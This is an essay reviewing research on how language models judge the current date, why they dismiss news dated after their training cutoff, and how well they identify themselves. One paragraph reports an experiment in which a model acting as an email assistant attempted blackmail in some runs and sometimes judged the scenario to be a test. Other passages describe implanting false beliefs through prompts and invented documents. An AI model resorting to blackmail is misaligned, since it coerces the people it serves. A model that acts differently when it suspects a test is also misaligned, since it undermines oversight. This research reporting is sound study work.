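The associative year is the current year implied by a model's choice of verb tense. To find it, van Adrichem and colleagues gave a model the words "In [year] there" and recorded how likely it was to continue with each of five verbs. "Was" and "were" count as past, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. (English often uses the present tense for the future, as in "In 2025 there is an election scheduled", so they did not separate those two.) The associative year is the first year for which the past tense is no longer the likelier choice:

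associative year = the first y for which P(past, given y) < P(present or future, given y)

With invented numbers, a model might behave like this:

| Year in the prompt | "was" or "were" | "is", "are" or "will" |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 70% | 23% |
| 2022 | 54% | 39% |
| 2023 | 41% | 52% |
| 2024 | 22% | 71% |

The model's associative year is 2023. In real models, the five verbs accounted for more than 90% of the probability on average, so leaving out other words has little effect. Six other openings, including one about a magic show, produced a similar change of tense, so the result did not depend on the exact wording. The researchers also tried sentences in which the verb comes before the year, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2019", and again found a sharp change at the training cutoff.

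The declarative year is the year a model states when asked for it. The researchers used ten prompts, including "As of today, what is the year?" and "Write a story, starting with the current year." They took the model's most probable answer to each, averaged the years and rounded the result. Averaging makes the measure strict, because one stray answer can change the result. For example, nine answers of 1988 and one of 2023 give 1992.

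### Where the two years come from

The associative year comes from pre-training. Among 13 models without post-training, it matched the year of the training cutoff in four, was off by one year in seven and by two years in two, for an average error of 0.85 years. Eight of the nine misses were too early, which would be expected if there is little text about the last months before a cutoff. Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to nine months, although one model gave the current date as January 2029, five years after its cutoff.

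OLMo 2 shows the connection with the training text most clearly, because its pre-training has two stages with different collections of text. The associative year was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage, depending on the size of the model, and 2023 or 2024 after the second. The researchers also counted the verbs that directly follow "In [year] there" in the training text, without using a language model. The year implied by this count rose from 2020 in the first stage to 2024 in the second. A looser count of years and verbs in the same sentence rose from 2017 to 2023. The associative year therefore seems to reflect fairly directly how people write about years. Post-training left it almost unchanged.

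The declarative year settles only in post-training, when OLMo 2's scattered answers all became 2023. Post-training teaches a model to answer questions and also shows it many examples containing years, so van Adrichem and colleagues separated the two effects. They removed every example that contained a number of 1000 or more and trained the model on the remaining 76% of the data. The resulting model gave a year for nine of the ten prompts, and all nine answers were 2021. It gave that year an average probability of 19%, compared with 47.5% for the same model trained with the years left in. Training on question answering was enough to make the answers agree, but the years in the examples moved them to 2023 and made the model more confident.

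No model's answers about current facts pointed to one consistent year. A model that names Pyeongchang as the latest host of the Winter Olympics, for example, is answering as if the year were between 2018 and 2021. The researchers asked OLMo 2 about 18 such facts, with three wordings for each. Before post-training, 4% of the answers were current as of the cutoff, 81% were real but out of date, and 15% were made up. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave a current answer 25% of the time.

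A model's knowledge can also extend past the year it assumes is current. The paper cites a September 2025 post by Simon Willison about Nano Banana, a Google image model with a documented cutoff of June 2025. Willison asked the model for the key events of December 2024, and it replied that this date was in the future.

### Tests inside the model

Two measures could give different years and still depend on the same internal mechanism. To test whether they do, van Adrichem and colleagues intervened in the workings of OLMo2-7B, the seven-billion-weight version of OLMo 2.

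A model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. The researchers searched these lists for a single quantity that determined the verb tense. They ran the model on a prompt with one year, such as 1960, and on another with a later year, such as 2050. Then they copied the quantity's value from the 2050 run into the 1960 run. If the quantity controls tense, the model should continue the 1960 sentence with "is" or "will".

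They found such a quantity in layers 4 to 22, at the last digit of the year, and checked it in several ways:

- A randomly chosen quantity gave the expected tense 14% of the time, which is just the share of test pairs in which the tense was not supposed to change.
- In a model with random weights, the search found nothing that worked.
- Settings copied from phrases such as "In Amsterdam there" mostly failed to control the tense.
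- Settings copied from sums such as "4 - 3 + 1741 is" worked more than 90% of the time in several early layers, but not in the late ones.

The researchers also switched off parts of the model, five layers at a time, and checked the effect on tense. The effect was largest for the parts that process the year in early layers and the last word of the prompt in later layers. The model retrieves a tense from a year much as it recalls facts, such as retrieving "Paris" from a mention of the capital of France.

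The researchers found no such consistent pathway for the declarative year. They switched off parts of the model while it completed four kinds of prompt: "What is the date today?", "What is the current year?", "Date today:" and "Current year:". The parts that mattered were roughly the same across ten variants of one wording, but changed from one wording to another. The most influential position was often the first word of the prompt, even when that word had nothing to do with time.

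This is weaker evidence than the finding about tense. The researchers did not repeat the search for a dial on the declarative year, and they tracked only its first three digits, so they could not see a change from 2023 to 2024. Switching off whole blocks of layers is also a crude method that could miss a shared mechanism. Still, the experiments show that the model can produce the same year by routes that appear to differ between questions.

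### Changing one year without the other

If both years came from one belief, changing that belief should change both years. Van Adrichem and colleagues tried three methods on OLMo2-1B, a smaller version with one billion weights.

The simplest method was to state the year in the system prompt. They first trained a copy of the model with the prompt "The current year is 2023", so that it would learn to use such a line, and then tested it with every year from 1900 to 2250. The trained copy stated the right year for 94.6% of the 351 targets and was off by 0.45 years on average. A copy without this training was right for 50.7%. The associative year matched the target in only six cases (1.7%), and even those matches mean little, because it stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said.

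Next, they changed the training examples. They post-trained eight versions of OLMo 2, each on text with all its years shifted by a fixed amount. One of these was the version that gave the year as 2223. Finally, they edited the weights, using methods that alter a small part of the model to change a particular association. One edit targeted the stated year and another targeted verb tense. The table gives some of the results, with the stated year before the slash and the year implied by tense after it.

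| Target year | Year in the system prompt | Training on shifted years | Edit aimed at the stated year | Edit aimed at tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2005 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2020 | 2005 / 2023 | 2023 / 1999 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
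| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

When told that the year is 1988, the model gives that year if asked. But when it continues phrases such as "In 2005 there", it prefers the past tense for every year up to 2021. If it consistently used 1988 as the current year, it would prefer "will" for 2005, and it would not treat any of the 34 years from 1988 to 2021 as finished. When told that the year is 2058, it makes the opposite mistake and already prefers the present or future tense for 2030.

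Training on shifted years matched the target associative year in one model of the eight, the one aimed at 2029. The results for 2041 and 2058 look like near misses, but a further measure makes them less impressive. The associative year records only where the tense first changes, so the researchers also scored the whole pattern from 1900 to 2250:

score = the average, over all years, of −ln P(correct tense for that year)

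A perfect pattern scores 0. Suppose the target is 1988 and the model gives the past tense a probability of 90% for both 1970 and 2005. The past tense is correct for 1970, so that year adds only 0.11 to the total before averaging. The correct tense for 2005 has a probability of 10%, so that year adds 2.30. A model that gave the two tenses equal odds in every year would score 0.69. The models trained towards 2041 and 2058 scored 1.24 and 1.52, worse than equal odds, even though the first change fell close to the target.

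The edit aimed at tense did much better. It brought the associative year within six years of the target in all eight models, with scores of 0.10 or less, but the models still stated 2022 or 2023. The edit aimed at the stated year hit its target exactly in all eight models but left the associative year between 2020 and 2023. The two years can therefore be moved separately, and none of the three methods reliably moved them together.

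Results were less consistent in larger and newer models. With a date in the system prompt, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B stated the right year for every target, and its associative year matched for 53.3%. Qwen3.5-9B also stated every year correctly, but its tense matched for only 1.1%. In Google's Gemma3-4B, the tense matched more often (39.9%) than the stated year (23.1%). Model size did not predict the result. The 1.7% figure comes from one very small model and can't be generalized to the assistants people use now, some of which may have stated and associative years that are much closer together.

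### From verb tense to disbelief

Van Adrichem and colleagues tested open models without search and did not study reasoning text or arguments with users. Applying their results to the recorded cases is an inference, and it fits some cases better than others.

This view fits Bing's first mistake, in which the chatbot stated that it was February 2023 but reasoned as if December 2022 had not arrived. A Gemini 2.5 user describes the same pattern in the forum post *Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues*. While reviewing a long document, the model gave the current date as 3 April 2025 but objected that the document referred to the future. Its examples included fires in Southern California in January 2025, US policy measures from January to March, and web pages that the document's footnotes listed as accessed on 1 April. All of these dates were earlier than the one the model had given.

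A single wrong belief about the date does not explain this well. The model gave the date as April 2025, which it would not have done if it simply believed the year was 2024, yet it treated March as still in the future. The stated date may have come from the prompt, and the model's sense of what had already happened from its training. But a mistake in comparing dates could have produced the same text, and one post is not enough to rule that out.

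Kaufman's case looks similar but has a simpler explanation. Gemini 3 Pro judged some of its search results to be simulated, then decided to answer as though they were real. It could do both while holding a single belief, just as a guest at a murder-mystery dinner can answer questions in character without believing in the murder. On this reading, the model believed that 2026 was fictional and had a policy of going along with fiction.

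The model may also have been undecided, since its reasoning text at one point listed several possible explanations for the date. A model that gives each explanation some probability has one uncertain view, and its text can lean towards different explanations at different points. Contradictory sentences are therefore not enough to show that a model has several beliefs.

Using the wrong verb tense does not amount to disbelieving the date. People who write last year's date on a form in January do not think it is still last year. Two of the Stanford results suggest that the associative year is a habit like this. The dial that controlled tense also worked with numbers taken from sums, such as 1741, which were not dates. The researchers also replaced the year with the name of an event, as in "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". These Games were in 2026, after the cutoff, yet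 OLMo 2 still preferred the past tense. In both tests, tense depended more on digits that look like a year than on when anything happened. In Kaufman's example, the doubt did not show in the grammar, because "is currently led by" is also correct for 2026.

Researchers at Google DeepMind measured how often Gemini models doubted that it was 2026. They gave the models 800 prompts asking for summaries of documents dated 2026, and had another model judge whether the reasoning or the answer expressed doubt about the year. They then trained copies of Gemini 3 Flash, as it was before post-training, on the same 10,000 prompts, changing only which model had written the responses. The doubt persisted after training on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not after training on responses from the models originally used to train OLMo 3.

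All these copies began with the same pre-training, so they presumably had much the same associative year. If that year caused the disbelief, they should all have doubted 2026. Instead, their disbelief depended largely on the responses used in post-training, which had hardly changed OLMo 2's verb tense. This counts against treating the associative year as a hidden belief that emerges when a model dismisses the news. But it doesn't contradict the wider view that a model's sense of the date has several parts. Disbelief may be another part, separate from both the stated year and the tense. The experiment can't show how often answers and reasoning disagree, because its score counts doubt in either one.

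A reader who commented on the Google DeepMind post had informally compared three open models. Two of Google's Gemma models disbelieved dates, but not much more than Qwen3.5-27B, which had stated every prompted year correctly in the Stanford tests and whose tense was the easiest to change. If the comparison holds up, a model can do well on both measures and still disbelieve dates. The comment gives no figures, so it is little more than a reason to run the test properly.

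### How much a model shares between tasks

In Batson's comparison, page five of a book has no connection to page 17. Experiments by Anthropic suggest that Claude is only partly like this. Anthropic used the J-lens, a method that finds the internal pattern linked to each word, to replace one pattern with another.

In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in it, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. This closely resembles OLMo 2 giving the year as 1988 while using verb tenses that fit the 2020s, because the intervention changed what the model reported but not a well-practised language habit.

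Another experiment suggests the opposite. The researchers replaced "France" with "China" while Claude answered questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All four answers changed correctly, to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and the yuan. If Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one replacement could not have changed all four answers.

Together these results suggest a narrower version of the view, in which a model may use one shared representation for what it reports and reasons about, alongside automatic habits that don't depend on it. The stated year and any conclusions drawn from it could then both depend on that representation, and only the grammar would not. OLMo 2's changing routes to the declarative year are some evidence against this, but OLMo 2 is a much smaller model than Claude.

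A date version of the country experiment would swap the pattern for one year with that for another, then ask the model what year it is, how old someone born in 1990 is, and whether a report from 2026 could be real. If all the answers changed, it would be fair to say the model has one belief about the date. The experiment would be difficult with some models because the J-lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single token, and those models split years into more than one. OLMo 2, for example, reads "2002" as "200" followed by "2".

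### A model that keeps arguing

Gemini 3's argument with Karpathy seems to contradict this view, because the model rejected one piece of evidence after another that the year was not 2024. In the thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, an earlier model maintained for several turns that it was 2024. People attribute beliefs to one another to explain this kind of persistence, which a book does not show because it cannot respond to a reader's objections.

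However, the conversation itself may partly cause the persistence. A model's input for each reply includes its earlier replies, and if two of those assert that the year is 2024, the next is likely to assert it too. Bing changed the date it gave to fit its first answer about the film, which suggests how strong this effect can be.

Yet a model can also give the same year consistently when it can't see its earlier answers. After post-training, OLMo 2 answered 2023 to all ten prompts, each put to it separately. Nobody disputed its answers, so this doesn't show that it would have defended 2023 against evidence. A fair test of Gemini 3 would have been to show it each of Karpathy's articles in a new conversation and see whether it settled on 2024 every time.

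The remaining dispute is partly about what the word "belief" requires. If it requires a single internal mechanism, the banana experiment is evidence against Claude having even a simple belief about fruit, and people might not meet that requirement either. If it requires only that statements, reasoning and actions fit together, a model can have a belief about the date in one conversation and lack one in another. By the second standard, it is fairly accurate to say that Gemini 3 believed it was 2024 when search was off, since everything Karpathy reports about its replies pointed to that year.

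The same shorthand is misleading for a model like Kaufman's, which matters when someone checks whether a model has the date right. Asking for the year tests only the declarative year. Gemini 3 Pro might well have passed that test, because its reasoning text repeated the prompt's date correctly even where it included doubts about that date.

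## Do models resist evidence about themselves more than other evidence?

Most of the news that models dismissed was not about them. Gemini 3 called reports about Warren Buffett and *Grand Theft Auto VI* fake, and Gemini 3 Pro doubted pages about the Department of War and rival models. A model can therefore disbelieve the news without reading anything about itself. A claim about itself might still make the disbelief worse, and the four explanations differ on whether to expect this.

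If missing knowledge causes the disbelief, a model should treat news of its own release like any other news that is equally far from what it learned. There is also no reason to expect a difference if a model has no single belief about the date. There is a reason if the disbelief comes from caution, because an attacker may have reason to mislead a model about its own situation. A model that expects tests might also trust a page about itself less than a football result, because test designers have more reason than ordinary users to write about the model.

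If models accept evidence about ordinary facts but resist evidence about themselves, that resistance needs its own explanation. If they treat both alike, the recorded cases are examples of a general conflict between what a model learned in training and the evidence it is shown. Counting rejections would not show which is true. A model's knowledge of its own family goes out of date quickly, so it may reject more claims about itself only because those claims are further from what it learned.

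### How deeply a supplied fact takes hold

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, published in November 2026, uses a strict measure of belief. A response counts as belief only if the model acts on a supplied fact and never mentions, even in its reasoning, that the fact came from the prompt. The researchers put invented facts in a marked slot in the system prompt of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked questions that depended on them. One invented fact was that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, and one question asked for a travel itinerary for Canada's capital.

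On simple questions, the model's belief rate was 0.09 before this training. The researchers then trained it on invented articles, textbook passages and scripts that each took a fact for granted. They put that fact before the text so that the model would learn to treat anything in that position as known. On facts that had not appeared in training, the belief rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

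The belief rate counts only responses that act on a fact without naming its source, so a low rate does not mean that the model rejected the fact. In a separate test with 80 facts, the untrained model acted on the fact in 30% of its responses, but did so without naming the source in only 8%. When the researchers rewrote the facts as news articles or policy documents, the trained model's belief rate fell from 0.77 to about 0.4 because it cited the document more often. After they used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on facts without mentioning the prompt, the rate stayed at 0.69 or above in every format. Citing the page is good practice for an assistant that reads search results, so the lower score for documents is not evidence that the model dismissed them.

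Results were weaker for facts dated after the model's cutoff, for a similar reason. The model knew nothing of the events, so it tended to attribute them to the prompt. It could still treat such facts as its own knowledge, and in one published response it "remembered" an invented claim that Tom Hanks had retired in February 2026. In another, it accepted that Apple was founded in 1995, then calculated the company's age as if the current year were 2023. The supplied date had replaced what the model learned about Apple, but the current year still came from its training. The researchers chose both examples from responses that had already passed their test, so the examples show that this can happen but not how often.

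The researchers also used the J-lens to look for doubt that the model did not express. They counted words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" among the ten words that the lens ranked highest in the model's middle layers. Just after the untrained model read an invented fact, the top ten included an average of 0.53 such words, compared with 0.007 after a true one. Training reduced the average for invented facts to 0.013. So a model can register doubt internally about ordinary subjects.

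In one experiment in the paper, the researchers told a larger trained model about its own situation. The model was playing an email assistant with an opportunity for blackmail, and they told it that its deployment was real. It attempted blackmail in 13 of 120 runs without this statement, 8 with it in the marked slot, 13 with it elsewhere in the system prompt and 20 with it in the user's message. These results do not establish that the model resisted evidence about itself, because it had called the scenario a test in only 5 of 120 runs to begin with, which left little suspicion for the statement to remove. The researchers do not claim that the model believed the statement, since a model can also go along with what it is told.

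Going along with a fact and believing it came apart more clearly a year earlier. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and tested three things: whether the model used a fact in related tasks, whether it kept to the fact when challenged, and whether its internal activity resembled its response to true statements. They compared three ways of implanting a fact:

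- a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 that Claude had written;
- an edit to a small part of the model's weights;
- training on 40,000 invented documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text.

Prompting and training on documents both led the model to use the false facts in code, recipes and rough estimates. The prompted model often abandoned a false fact when told to answer from first principles, or when another model argued with it over four turns. The trained model mostly kept the fact under the same tests and sometimes tried to persuade the other model. Training failed mainly on facts that contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. The trained model used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. Editing the weights worked poorly throughout.

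The untrained Llama also tended to favour false accounts of events after its cutoff over true ones. The researchers had chosen surprising true stories, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and written false versions in which the events had not happened. On open questions about these events, the model declined to answer half of the time, saying that they came after its cutoff. A model with no information about a period will often guess that nothing surprising happened in it, including at the model's own developer.

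### Facts that changed after the cutoff

Invented facts are a poor substitute for real news in experiments, because a model is right to resist them. Older experiments on text that contradicts a model's memory have the same weakness, since many used altered or machine-written passages. *ViAdminShift* (2026) reports that question-answering models in 2021 relied too much on memorised answers when researchers swapped the names in a passage. It also reports that language models in 2024 accepted coherent evidence against their memory, but often kept the memorised answer when they saw evidence for both answers. *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025) similarly concludes from two 2024 studies that models can follow outside facts when the text is coherent and unambiguous.

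*BlindToChange* tests real changes, with search on. Its researchers collected 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from public office that took place from February to June 2026, all after the reported cutoffs of the eight models they tested. They asked about each change directly and indirectly. For the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who died on 5 March, a direct question might be whether he was alive, and the matching indirect question was which veteran British computer scientists could write a new foreword for a book. The researchers kept an indirect question only if the model, with search off, had recommended the person in all three attempts. They scored each model on up to 200 questions of each kind.

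The table gives the share of correct answers at high reasoning effort for the six models that the researchers could test with the provider's own search tool.

| Model | Deaths, asked directly | Deaths, not mentioned | Offices, asked directly | Offices, not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
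| Qwen3.7-Max | 100% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |

On these subjects, most of the models accept the news when someone asks about it directly, but they often don't search for it when nobody mentions the change. The researchers examined the failures using a shared search tool that recorded every query. For deaths, the model never searched for news of the death in at least 75% of the failures in 13 of 15 combinations of model and settings. In those combinations, at most a quarter of the failures could therefore involve a model that retrieved the news and still recommended the dead person.

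Someone who saw only Claude Opus 4.7's recommendations might conclude that it refused to accept recent deaths, when often it hadn't searched. With the shared tool at low effort, it got only 26.5% of the indirect questions about deaths right, the worst result of any model, but it ran no search on 68% of them. Where it searched at least twice, it was right 79% of the time, close to the median of 82% across the other combinations.

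The direct questions provide an easy baseline for ordinary facts. The death of an elderly scientist is unsurprising, and asking whether he is alive prompts a model to check. The scoring covers only the final answer, so a model would pass if it treated the obituary as fiction in its reasoning but still reported the death. None of the changes concerns an AI model.

Models can also mishandle a change when they have the newer information. Wallat, Nejdl and Sikdar (2026) found in *When Facts Change* that smaller models rarely detect a conflict between old and new information, while larger ones detect it but fail to act on their own judgment that the fact is of a kind that changes. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model gives an outdated fact by default, although the newer one is in its weights and can be drawn out. This happened at rates of 4.1% to 10.3% across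 four open models. The researchers could reverse the outdated answer in 72 to 85% of these cases by copying internal activity at a single layer from one run to another. The preference for old information that some people see in a model's account of itself therefore also appears with ordinary facts about who holds a position.

### What models take themselves to be

The best recent evidence on what models believe about themselves comes from quick experiments. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked the latest Claude and OpenAI models, "Which AI model do you think you are?" He sent the question without a system prompt through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Each model could make several guesses and give each one a weight.

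The models correctly identified their family, such as Claude or ChatGPT, but not their version or their tier (the size class, such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus for Claude). They also estimated their own ability poorly. Variengien asked them to estimate their score on the Epoch Capability Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Claude Fable 5.2 and the much smaller Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, and recent models generally estimated too low.

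He then gave models free access to the web and to coding tools to read about current models and test themselves. They barely revised their views. Most of the revisions happened because a model worked out its training cutoff and inferred that it must be one of the models released after that date. Variengien suggests that a model's view of itself comes more from text about earlier well-known models than from its own performance. Developers train these models on millions of attempts at very hard tasks, yet the models' views of themselves do not seem to reflect their ability to do those tasks.

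The models may have seemed to resist evidence about themselves partly because much of that evidence was weak. A model can learn about its own ability from a web page with Fable 5.2's benchmark scores only if it knows that it is Fable 5.2. It also learns little from solving a few problems it wrote itself, unless it knows how other models do on the same problems. The models did change their minds in response to the inference from the cutoff, which doesn't require them to know their own name or how other models perform. There would be much better evidence of resistance if a model ran a published benchmark on itself, compared the result with published scores and still kept its old estimate.

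Variengien's test also leaves out the system prompt, which supplies the model's name in ordinary chat applications. It covers models from two companies, but not Gemini, the source of most of the recorded dismissals. The weights that models gave their guesses did not have to add up to one, so they are not proper probabilities. The findings he lists include no matching test on another subject, which is the biggest gap for deciding whether models treat evidence about themselves differently. If Fable 5.2 were just as slow to revise its estimate of a new Gemini model's ability, the result would not show any special resistance to evidence about itself.

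Variengien's models underestimated themselves, but models in another study were overconfident when they predicted whether they would solve Python coding tasks before trying them. They were also bad at telling the tasks they could do from those they couldn't, according to the post *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* In the companion paper, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan (2025) concludes that a lack of awareness of their own abilities hinders models that work as agents. The results may differ from Variengien's partly because the two tests measure different things. A model can overrate its chance of solving a particular task and still identify itself as an older model when asked to place itself among named models.

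Reputation seems to affect these guesses too. *Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether models recognise their own writing. It found that they appear to assume GPT, Claude and occasionally Gemini are the best models, and often attribute good text to those models.

A model's mistakes about itself can also support one another. In the forum thread *Getting served Gemini 1.5 Pro, is that expected?*, a paying user of a Gemini Flash model asked it for its version because it was performing badly, and it answered that it was Gemini 1.5 Pro. The user then asked for the last event it knew of without searching. It named the solar eclipse of 8 April 2024, which was consistent with the older model, and the user wondered whether Google was running old versions to cope with demand. Another participant thought this very unlikely, because old models cost more to run and mixing generations would break other features.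 The date was weak confirmation of the name, since both probably came from the same outdated training text. The thread doesn't show a model rejecting evidence, because nobody gave it any.

### From "this model exists" to "I am this model"

A news page can establish that a company has released a model. It cannot by itself tell the model reading it, "This is you". The reader has to take a further step, which can be written as a product of two probabilities:

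P(I am M) = P(M exists) × P(I am M, given that M exists)

Suppose a Claude model with no system prompt reads a page announcing a new model, M. Say, with invented numbers, that it gave M a 5% chance of existing before it read the page. The information it has about its family and rough cutoff fits M and four older releases equally well, so it gives itself a 20% chance of being M if M exists. The page raises the chance that M exists to 99%, but the chance that it is M rises only from 1% to about 20%. The model can therefore accept the whole announcement and still be right to think that it is probably a different model.

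Knowing the exact cutoff would not help much, because several releases can share one. *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs* estimates that all Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards have the same cutoff. Developers also often build a model family by training smaller models to reproduce a finished model's abilities. How much people use each model matters more. If half of all conversations with the five candidates were with M, the reader's chance of being M would be about 50% instead of 20%.

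A model can readily accept a claim about itself when the claim appears in the system prompt. *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically* includes a response in which GPT 5.5 lists what it can infer about its situation. It gives "Very high" confidence to being a deployed OpenAI model identified as GPT 5.5, citing the system prompt as evidence, and the same confidence to OpenAI still existing. The response shows no sign of resistance, but this is only one exchange, and a web page would carry less authority than text from the operator.

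A model that says "I am not Fable 5.2" may be wrongly denying that Fable 5.2 exists, which is a dismissal of evidence if it has read the announcement. Or it may accept the release but guess wrongly about its own identity. Users can easily mistake this wrong guess for a denial that the model exists. To test for dismissal fairly, researchers have to ask the assistant separately whether Fable 5.2 exists and whether it is Fable 5.2.

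A model that reads a release announcement but does not apply it to itself might be struggling to reason with new information rather than stubbornly rejecting it. In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and Wu (2026) gave models updated facts that conflicted with what they had learned, then set them multi-step reasoning problems in general knowledge, code and mathematics. Models could do worse with the updates than without them, and their results worsened as the number of updates grew. Some models failed to use the new facts faithfully, and some reasoned badly even when they did use them.

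### An experiment that would decide it

A direct test would give a model with search on three equally surprising and equally well-sourced claims: one about its own release, one about a rival's release and one about an unrelated event. To match the surprise, researchers would first ask the model, with search off, how likely each claim was. To match the sources, they would have the search tool return the same number of pages for each claim, from similar outlets and with similar dates.

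The questions about each subject would also have to set the same kind of task. *Task Matters* (2026) found that the harm from contradictory text depends on how much a task relies on the model's own knowledge, as well as on how plausible the contradiction is. Asking a model to summarise a page about an election but to explain its own abilities would vary the task as well as the subject. The test should also include false claims supported by equally convincing pages, because otherwise a model that accepts every claim would look ideal.

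Researchers could make the comparison fairer still by showing the same announcements to models from different companies. Each release would then be news about the self for one model and about a rival for the others, so any oddity in a particular announcement would largely cancel out. With invented rejection rates for true claims, the results might look like this:

| Model reading the pages | Claude release | Gemini release | GPT release | Unrelated event |
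|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 12% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini | 16% | 24% | 16% | 16% |
| GPT | 5% | 5% | 9% | 5% |

On average, the models here reject 15% of claims about their own release, 9% of claims about a rival's release and 9% of unrelated claims. Gemini rejects more claims of every kind than the other models do, but each model rejects claims about its own release most often. If the models had rejected claims about their own and their rivals' releases equally often, and both more often than unrelated claims, the problem would be AI news in general. The researchers would need about 460 independent readings of each kind of claim to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 9% and 15% at the usual 5% threshold. They should score the reasoning text as well as the answer, since Gemini 3 Pro's doubts in Kaufman's exchanges appeared only in the reasoning.

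Testing this is difficult because the result may depend on whether the system prompt names the model. If it doesn't, the model may not recognise its own release, and the claim becomes like any other about a Claude or GPT model. If the prompt gives the full name and version, the model already has evidence of its release before it reads a web page, so the claim is no longer surprising. A test could give only the family name. Alternatively, it could name the version and use a different claim about it, such as a surprising benchmark result, alongside an equally surprising result for a rival.

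Neither *BlindToChange* nor Variengien reports whether models resist evidence about themselves more than other evidence. *BlindToChange* uses live search and carefully matched questions, but none of them are about AI models. Variengien includes questions about the model itself, without matching questions on other subjects.

The closest evidence is the informal test by Tom's Guide, which asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini five questions about recent news, including one about the newest flagship Claude model. ChatGPT correctly named Fable 5.1, while Gemini named Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Claude 4.6 called Opus 5 the newest flagship available to the public, although its answer also mentioned Fable 5.1. It must have got that name from search or its prompt, because Fable 5.1 was released long after its cutoff. Claude also wrongly named the iPhone 17 as Apple's latest and missed that Google Home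 worked with other companies' AI, so two of its three errors were not about Claude models. Five questions from one reporter can't establish a rate, and the answers were out of date rather than dismissive, but they give no sign that Claude was worse informed about Anthropic than about Apple or Google.

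## Do a stated date, live search or further training end the disbelief?

An operator can state the date in the system prompt, a user can turn on search, and a developer can train the model further. The four explanations differ on which of these remedies should work, so the results also help show what causes the disbelief.

| Explanation | A stated date | Live search | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
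| Missing knowledge | Corrects the year, but not the model's knowledge of events | Ends the disbelief if it returns current pages | Newer text helps |
| Caution | Helps if the operator supplies it, less if a user does | Helps most when separate outlets agree | Practice with genuine news helps; more training against prompt injection may hurt |
| Suspicion of a test or fiction | May add to the suspicion | Does little, because the tool may be staged | Helps if the examples link late dates with real use |
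| No single belief | Changes the year the model states, perhaps nothing else | Changes answers on the subject searched | Changes mainly what the examples target |

### Developers' wording on dates and cutoffs

When no date is stated, a model may reply that it doesn't know the date. In June 2025, according to *Importance of Time Information in Gemini and Current Time Handling*, Gemini replied in AI Studio that it had no built-in clock and could not give the date. Two months earlier, users of the same site had reported that a Gemini model responded as if it were 2024. Stating the date removes this uncertainty, and Willison notes that almost every provider does so.

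In August 2025, the date appeared in the second line of Anthropic's *Prompt di sistema di Claude Opus 4.1* (2025). A year later, it appeared only once in Claude Fable 5.1's prompt, a few lines from the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, thinks the later position makes sense for caching, in which a provider saves its processing of the unchanged start of a prompt and reuses it. When a date near the top changes, everything after it has to be processed again.

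Anthropic now puts the current date in the same sentence as the cutoff. The entry for 9 November in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026) gives the end of May 2025 as that model's reliable knowledge cutoff, more than 17 months earlier. As in Opus 4.7's prompt, the model has to answer like someone from the cutoff month talking to someone in the present. A model that follows this instruction should expect its information to be old, an explanation missing from Gemini 2.5's list in April 2025.

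Claude follows a rule that it "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify. The rule guards against flat denials, like ChatGPT's denial of Maduro's capture, and against agreeing with things a user has made up. In Fable 5.1's prompt, Anthropic added that Claude should admit when it can't verify a web address, figure, name or fact it gives.

Anthropic has also added sentences to its system prompts to prevent particular denials. Opus 4.6's prompt includes a statement that Trump is president. Anthropic dropped it for Opus 4.7, and *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) attributes the removal to the newer model's later cutoff. *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the brief suspension of Fable 5 and adds that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Each sentence works for only one event, and someone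 at the company has to foresee the denial.

All this wording comes from prompts for chats with search off. Anthropic publishes no others, so outsiders can't read any instructions it gives Claude about weighing search results against what the model learned in training.

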